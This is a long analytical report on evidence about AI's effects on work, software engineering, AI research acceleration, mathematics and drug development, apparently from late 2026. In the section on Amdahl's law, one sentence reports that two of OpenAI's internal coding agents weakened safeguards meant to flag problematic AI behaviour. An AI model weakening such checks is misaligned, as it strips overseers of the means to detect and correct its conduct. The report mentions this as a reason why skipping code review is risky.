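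*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. It covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Both did much better than the models that failed every task in a colleague's attempt to automate his own job that February, but Hong found the following month that even newer models fell short of the standard for an employee. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 65% at Epoch AI and 21% on the freelance projects come from different work, but much of the gap is due to marking. At Epoch AI, a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria earns two-thirds of the marks, even though someone still has to finish it.

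### What happened in real workplaces

Large gains on a task can fail to raise workers' pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations that chatbots should affect strongly, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, and compared employers that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

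Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour in a Danish week of 37 hours. In an earlier survey by Humlum and Vestergaard, workers estimated that ChatGPT could halve the time for about a third of their tasks. If those tasks take up a third of the week, the potential saving is about 17%, more than five times what users later reported. The two economists estimate that only 3 to 7% of the value of the time saved reached workers as higher pay. At that rate, a 3% saving raises pay by at most 0.2%, far too little to detect in payroll data.

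The records measure pay and hours, so they would not show whether an employer got more or better work for the same wages. Although they are strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots, they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because they end in 2024, before agents could complete a substantial share of freelance projects.

A randomised trial inside companies also found small time savings on work people do alone. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week by the second half of the six-month trial. The researchers detected no change in the amount or type of other work people did. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need their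 colleagues' agreement to cancel a meeting or change who signs off a report.

The gains have been larger where a company fitted AI to one narrow job. Merali cites a 14% rise in productivity at a call centre that used a model developed in 2020 or 2021, which was far weaker than those now in use. A call centre handles thousands of similar conversations and can measure success quickly, so the company could tell whether the tool worked and give it to every agent.

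### Whether the model, the user or the organisation sets the limit

Model ability was no longer the main constraint on short written tasks in 2025. The strongest models scored above six on their own, while professionals using them scored 4.3. More compute would have raised the models' scores but, on Merali's evidence, not the professionals'. Model ability is still the main constraint on most whole freelance projects, and even Claude Fable 5.2 fails on 59% of them, but models are improving quickly at this work.

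How much people use AI at work matters more than how fast each use is. Generative AI assisted no more than 3.5% of American work hours in an early survey, according to Narayanan's figures. At that level of use, a year of model progress that cuts the time for assisted work by 8% would save at most 0.3% of all hours. Doubling the hours in which people use AI would save as much additional time as a second year of progress. Employers influence how much workers use AI. In Denmark, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they did not.

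But encouragement alone would not remove the plateau in quality. To benefit from a model that does better work than its staff, a company has to know which tasks the model does well enough for its answers to be sent out unedited. That requires a record of how often its answers were right, kept by people who can judge them. A translation agency can build such a record in a week, while a consulting firm may wait years to learn whether its advice was good.

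## Software development and AI research

Programmers can check some of a model's work by running the code, which is not possible with a long memo. Software should therefore be one of the first fields where stronger models increase output. AI companies also write software, so faster programming could speed up research on the next model, and that model could speed up programming again.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

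METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of AI in programming in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

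In one trial, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The result is out of date as a measure of AI, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 44 points below the best model of November 2026. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying it to other settings, because these developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured result is the more lasting finding, because many later claims about AI and programming depend on programmers' self-reports.

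The trial's measure was also more useful than that of most studies, because Becker and colleagues fixed the jobs in advance and timed each one, including any corrections that a reviewer demanded. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. Studies in real workplaces had found 14 to 51% more output, but they counted lines of code, saved changes ("commits") or submissions for approval ("pull requests"). AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

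### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated that tasks took 6% less time across the whole sample.

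METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if a developer withholds even one task. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and a tenth that takes 20. AI saves 5% on each of the nine and cuts the tenth to two hours, which halves the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%.

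METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done by hand. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably a lower bound.

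Estimates of how far the true saving exceeds that bound are mostly guesswork. TFD got a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data. These assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, but they can't account for tasks unlike any that the developers submitted, such as the one that AI would have shortened from 20 hours to two.

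### Eight times the code

Measures of code output suggest a far bigger change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared programs per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to METR, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub by early 2026. Neither figure shows how many faults the code contained, how long colleagues spent reviewing it or whether anyone uses it.

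The quantity of code written at Anthropic can be roughly compared with its results, because the company's engineers are trying to produce better models and outsiders have measured how fast the models improve. METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

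| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8-fold |
| Researchers' productivity with AI, by their own estimate, April 2026 | about 4-fold |
| Pace of improvement in its models since October 2025 | about 1.9-fold |

The rows are only loosely comparable because their periods and units differ. The last row may also understate the growth in useful work, because keeping up the same pace of research tends to take more effort each year. The extra code has evidently produced more progress, but much less than eight times as much.

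The 1.9 estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached their conclusions. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

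The evidence is thinner for ordinary software projects. METR's second trial timed whole jobs and found no statistically significant time saving, when coding agents were already spreading among developers. The extra code written since then has probably produced some additional useful software, but counts of lines and commits don't measure how much.

### Amdahl's law

A large increase in code can produce a small increase in results even if all of the code is good. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If p is the share of the time that a part takes up, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

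1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a developer spends 30% of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and talking to users. If AI doubles coding speed, a job that took 100 hours takes 85, and output rises by 18%. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the job still takes 70 hours, and output rises by 43%.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
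|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doubling the speed of 60% of the work gives the same gain as finishing 30% of it instantly. A company that already writes code quickly therefore gains more from a model that can do other parts of the job than from one that writes code even faster. Speeding up 30% of the work eightfold, which matches the increase in Anthropic's line count, would raise output by only 36%.

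The formula assumes that the other parts of the work stay the same, but AI can make them longer. Suppose that reviewing code takes another 20 of the original 100 hours, and that AI-written code takes twice as long to review. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the job takes 105 hours, 5 more than without AI. If writing is instantaneous, the job takes 90 hours, a gain of 11%. Skipping the review is risky. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

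Amdahl's law can also be applied in reverse, using METR's estimate to work out how much time AI saved. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, it made progress there about 72% faster. Assuming that progress is proportional to research output, AI must have saved at least 42% of the total time. If writing code takes 30% of the time, writing it faster could save at most 30%, so agents must have been doing other parts of the research as well.

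### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measures how much of this other work agents can do. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports that success rates between August and mid-October ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

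OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to delegate what agents do well, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents. Better delegation would still save time, but the higher success rate would be weaker evidence of how the next model will do.

The time saved by delegating a task to an AI agent depends on how quickly someone can tell whether the agent succeeded. For example, an agent might attempt a task that would take a researcher three hours. The researcher then spends half an hour checking the result and redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. This saves an average of 11 minutes if the agent succeeds 23% of the time and 53 minutes if it succeeds 46% of the time, so doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times as large. If checking took an hour and a half, delegation would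 save no time at either rate.

Agents often help with tasks they do not complete unaided, so unaided success is a strict standard. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Those success rates also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Anthropic uses a looser measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution.

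OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents. This evidence comes from enthusiastic users at a company that sells the product, and their confidence may be misplaced, as it was for the developers in METR's first trial.

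### How AI could offset its own diminishing returns

Each step in AI capability takes more computing power than the last, though better methods partly offset the increase. So far, human researchers have found most of these methods. If AI finds new ones faster, and the resulting models find the next ones faster still, progress could keep speeding up even without more chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

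AI that helps to improve AI doesn't guarantee one. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before, and the loop sustains itself only if AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers that has to exceed one:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better methods > 1

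They set the first number at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in methods adds 0.065 points to the Epoch index and a tenfold improvement adds about 15. A 15% increase in research effort eventually makes methods 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to the index. For the cycle to sustain itself, that extra point must raise research effort by at least another 15%.

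They base the actual figure on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 index points since February 2025, when measured gains from AI were close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

At 9%, a point gained by adding compute eventually leads to another 0.56 of a point through better research, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3 points. This feedback would more than double the gain from each further increase in compute, but progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

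Both the estimated gain and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If Anthropic's staff overrated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true gain was about 2.7-fold, or 6% per point. The threshold could also be too high. In one estimate they list, methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new point to add more than the last, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

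*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model and also finds the question open. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. Both have to grow fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold up research even with a vast number of automated researchers, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

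Tadepalli's best estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research leads to 3.45 doublings in capability and 1.07 in efficiency. Any value above one sustains the loop. The efficiency estimate is barely above one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. Both papers' results therefore depend heavily on how fast methods are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by as much as a factor of ten.

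### What could hold the loop back

**Human labour.** If agents can do nine-tenths of the research and people must do the rest, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. The limit is looser if researchers can make up for a scarce input with a plentiful one, for example by running a hundred experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, no task can replace another and Amdahl's law holds exactly. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and at that value the paper's formula allows a speed-up of more than 300-fold with the same nine-tenths automated. The limit is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

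In 2026, people mostly contributed judgement about what to try. AI's weaker judgement was still a limit, but that limit seems to be receding. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, and said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. At Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

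Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and an AI agent that has an idea sooner doesn't make the test run faster. If a project takes two days of thinking and programming and five days of training, agents that did the thinking and programming instantly would shorten it from seven days to five. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

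Small tests use less compute, but their results may not hold for larger models. One study found that methods for initial training had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that many of the gains appear only at great scale. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips could neither find nor use them. But researchers may have found these methods because they were looking for them while compute was growing quickly, and they might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

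An attempt to estimate how well more researchers can make up for less compute was inconclusive. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount but only 30% of compute to keep the agents, which hints that compute was harder to do without. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the supply of compute had grown too, so the record doesn't show that agents can get more out of the same chips.

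Coding agents also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Emberson measures the trend at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year of monthly doubling would raise the median researcher's usage from $2,400 to nearly $10 million a day, so this growth has to slow soon, however valuable the agents are.

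**Data.** Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods may come from better training data. Filtering out poor text seems to help only once, but developers can keep building new exercises for reinforcement learning, and AI could design some of them. According to one analysis, data won't become a bottleneck because most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. Researchers have hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, so the evidence is weaker than for labour or compute.

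The loop could also speed up in some areas and stall in others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and agents cut the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls by 45%, and even making that process free would only halve it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with AI quickly using up the improvements it is good at finding and further progress then depending on the rest.

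METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic within the next year. But its measurements cover well-specified tasks, and acceleration on those may not extend to work whose quality is harder to judge. Such an acceleration also would not raise GDP in proportion, because even unlimited software is only one input among many. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress where a computer can verify the answer, as in programming, games and mathematics.

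## Mathematics: rapid results where a computer can check the answer

In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

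It was one of many problems resolved in this period. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Over a longer period, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half are still unresolved a century after being proposed. At that rate, a list of 100 problems would average about a third of a resolution every six months, so the recent pace was roughly 90 times as fast. The two lists differ and both favour problems that people remember, so the multiple is only a rough guide.

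The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, all from a model it had not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

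Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, even though a computer can search for these quickly. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### Why results could arrive so fast

Many of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number, then writes the two numbers as 2j and 2k and their sum as 2(j + k). Lean accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or an earlier theorem, so it rejects gaps that a tired human referee might let through as obvious.

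Anyone who trusts the checker needs to read only the definitions and the claim. A mistake in either would still be serious. For example, if someone defined an even number as one that equals some whole number, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even.

One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. With a computer checking the proof, a reader can check just the claim, which takes up nine lines of Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved. Leech and colleagues see little room for error or trickery in those nine lines.

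Checking can also be very quick. Alpöge announced in July that an AI model had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. He posted the result on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). His proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it certified the proof the following day. A theorem needs no factory, clinical trial or regulatory approval. Awarding the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis has been the slowest step so far. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who should receive it, because its rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Math*.

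Automatic checking probably also helps developers train the models, because a proof checker can grade millions of attempts during reinforcement learning without a human judge.

But people had already done much of the preparation. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before AI models began solving them (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which only 1,939, or about 3%, are stated in Lean. AI can translate the rest, but someone has to confirm that each translation matches the intended problem.

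### What a solution costs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute used for the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a costlier version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000, not counting failed attempts. The model made about 17 attempts for each full solution, so if every attempt cost the same, each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Even the higher figure is at most a few months' pay for a mathematician.

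Earlier figures suggest that better models raised the success rate. OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had solved ten problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, using tokens worth roughly $2,000. The wording suggests that this was the total, but the programmer Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, took it as the price of each solution, so a solution cost between $200 and $2,000. OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right, the rate of full solutions had tripled by October without an obvious rise in the cost of each attempt, though the October problems may also have been easier.

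The hardest problems took far more computing. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that they can, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The company used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), and they took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 300,000 times the three hours an average October result took. The comparison is crude, since an agent-hour may not match an hour of ChatGPT Pro and the agents were also working on the other open Millennium problems.

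The 88 hours also exclude earlier work by other researchers. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that it launched the agents after hearing rumours that others had resolved two of these problems. Such rumours are useful because they suggest that a solution can be found. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with heavy use of AI, before a breakthrough in August.

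These costs are a poor guide to what ten times more compute would achieve. OpenAI could try 40,000 problems instead of 4,000. At the same success rate it would get ten times as many solutions, but the additional problems would probably matter less than the first 4,000. Alternatively, it could use ten times as much compute on each of the original problems, but the published figures don't show how many more it would then solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warns that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If he is right, returns could diminish as they did for BP's exploratory wells, because people choose the best prospects first.

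### The work left for people

When OpenAI released the October papers, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. The other results, more than 200, needed human readers or further work in Lean. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

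Some of the papers also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results in the same release, so an error in either could invalidate the proof.

Even a certified proof may not help mathematicians understand why a theorem is true. One October paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports this in *The Mathocalypse* and adds that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one part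 of the construction achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

Other specialists learned something from the solutions within days. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique from his own research in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated. Proofs can also become shorter. Five days after the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that outside computer checks confirmed both.

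Who should pay for this work is in dispute. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects that AI companies take the prestige while researchers verify and explain the results without pay or credit. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Its mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

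### From theorem to practical use

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly in sound, images and radio. The old method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and the new one takes about n (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the exact number of nines may differ slightly. On a billion data points, the old method needs about 30 billion steps. With that exponent, and if everything else were equal, the new method would save about a hundredth of a step.

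The results on prime numbers are similar. For the number of primes below 10^16, the October theorem limits the error of the standard prediction to roughly 10^14, and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly 10^8. The limit mathematicians can prove is now a million times tighter, but computers had already counted those primes exactly. Leech and colleagues point out that some algorithms no longer need to rely on chance, but the versions that do were already fast.

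Aaronson argues that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics benefits the rest of science. He expects some of the new ideas to find practical uses once people understand them. Earlier mathematics also found practical uses, after delays that varied widely.

| Mathematics | Year | Practical use | Year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem on remainders | 1763 | RSA encryption | 1977 | 214 years |
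| Boole's algebra of logic | 1847 | Shannon's design of switching circuits | 1937 | 90 years |
| Radon's formula for rebuilding an object from its projections | 1917 | First CT scan of a patient | 1971 | 54 years |
| Compressed sensing (recovering an image from few measurements) | 2006 | US clearance for use in heart MRI | 2017 | 11 years |
| Polar codes (correcting errors in transmission) | 2009 | Selection for 5G phone networks | 2016 | 7 years |

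The table includes only successes, and many theorems are never applied. Researchers developed the two methods with the shortest delays with applications in mind, whereas most of the problems in the October release came from pure mathematics. Applying Euler's theorem also required computers and people who wanted to send secrets between them, so more mathematicians in 1800 would not have shortened that delay.

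Radon's formula is better evidence that mathematics could be put to use faster now. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the CT scanner, worked out the mathematics again in the 1960s because he did not know of Radon's paper. An AI model trained on both mathematics and medical physics could point an engineer to the right theorem in minutes and write the software to try it out, though a new scanner would still need testing and approval.

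Cryptography is the clearest recent example of rapid use, because a new attack matters as soon as someone finds it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, which cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the public avoided a weak standard with very little disruption.

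An attack on a system already in use would be much more expensive, because banks, phone makers and governments would have to replace it everywhere. AIAIAI.FYI lists as a rumour a Washington Post report that technology companies are speeding up their encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned of an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. If the report is true, a mathematical result has already changed what companies do, though mainly by making them spend money to keep the security they thought they had.

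### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

In most sciences, a computer cannot confirm that an idea is right. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about six times what Danish workers reported for chatbots in 2024. Nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

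Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows faster. Suppose a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so its backlog grew by two. With AI it produces 15 and tests nine. The backlog now grows by six a month, but the laboratory tests 12.5% more hypotheses than before, and it may choose better ones because it has more to choose from. Still, the number of tests has risen far less than the number of hypotheses, which is up 50%. A model that suggested 30 hypotheses a month would add little unless it also helped the laboratory choose better ones or test them faster.

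The seven hours saved are scientists' own estimates and are less certain than the backlog. Programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Scientists can count untested hypotheses more easily than hours saved, although the survey did not check either answer against laboratory records. The value of the saved time also depends on the field. A theorist can spend seven extra hours on another proof, while a biologist waiting three weeks for cells to grow may spend them writing down more hypotheses.

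## Drug development: faster discovery, slow trials

To find out whether a new medicine works, a company has to give it to patients and wait to see whether they improve, and most candidates fail. AI has shortened the work that comes before these trials, but the trials themselves have recently become longer.

### From target to approval

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that changes this activity and test it in cells and animals. In Phase 1 trials, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and see how the body processes it. In Phase 2, they look for the first signs that it helps patients. In Phase 3, they try to confirm the benefit in a larger group, often against a placebo (a dummy treatment). A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration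 (FDA), then reviews the evidence.

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage involved between 2000 and 2018:

| Stage | Months until the next stage | People per trial | Cost per candidate | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | | $12m | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | $7m | 60% |
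| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | $21m | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | $89m | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | | $3m | 88% |

Multiplying the shares gives an 8.5% chance that a candidate entering laboratory tests reaches the market, or 12.5% for one entering Phase 1. The stages take almost ten years in total, not counting the time needed to choose a target. But clinical development alone took a median of ten years in 2025, according to newer figures in IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Sertkaya and colleagues assume that the phases overlap, whereas IQVIA, a company that runs trials, finds long gaps between them.

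Cheaper drug discovery is clearly worth more than Santoro (2026) suggests in an essay on the investment boom in AI drug discovery, which argues that designing the molecule was never the expensive part. This is true for a single successful drug, where laboratory and animal tests make up only 7% of spending. But the share rises to 27% when the laboratory work on the about eleven candidates that fail for each approved drug is included. Companies also spend this money years before they earn anything. Once Sertkaya and colleagues include the cost of tying up capital, the total is $879 million per approved drug, and the early work accounts for 40% of it. The 40% is approximate because they took the ratio of laboratory to trial costs from an older study.

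### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because it runs opposite to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

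Research tools improved enormously over the same decades. The first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, and the price later fell to about $1,000. *Managing risks in drug discovery* adds that an ordinary smartphone is more than ten times as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Scannell and colleagues gave several causes. New drugs have to improve on old ones that work well and cost little, and regulators have become more cautious. Companies also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules in laboratory models that poorly predict results in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, analyzed that last problem mathematically and found that raising the correlation between a laboratory model and the results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times more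 molecules.

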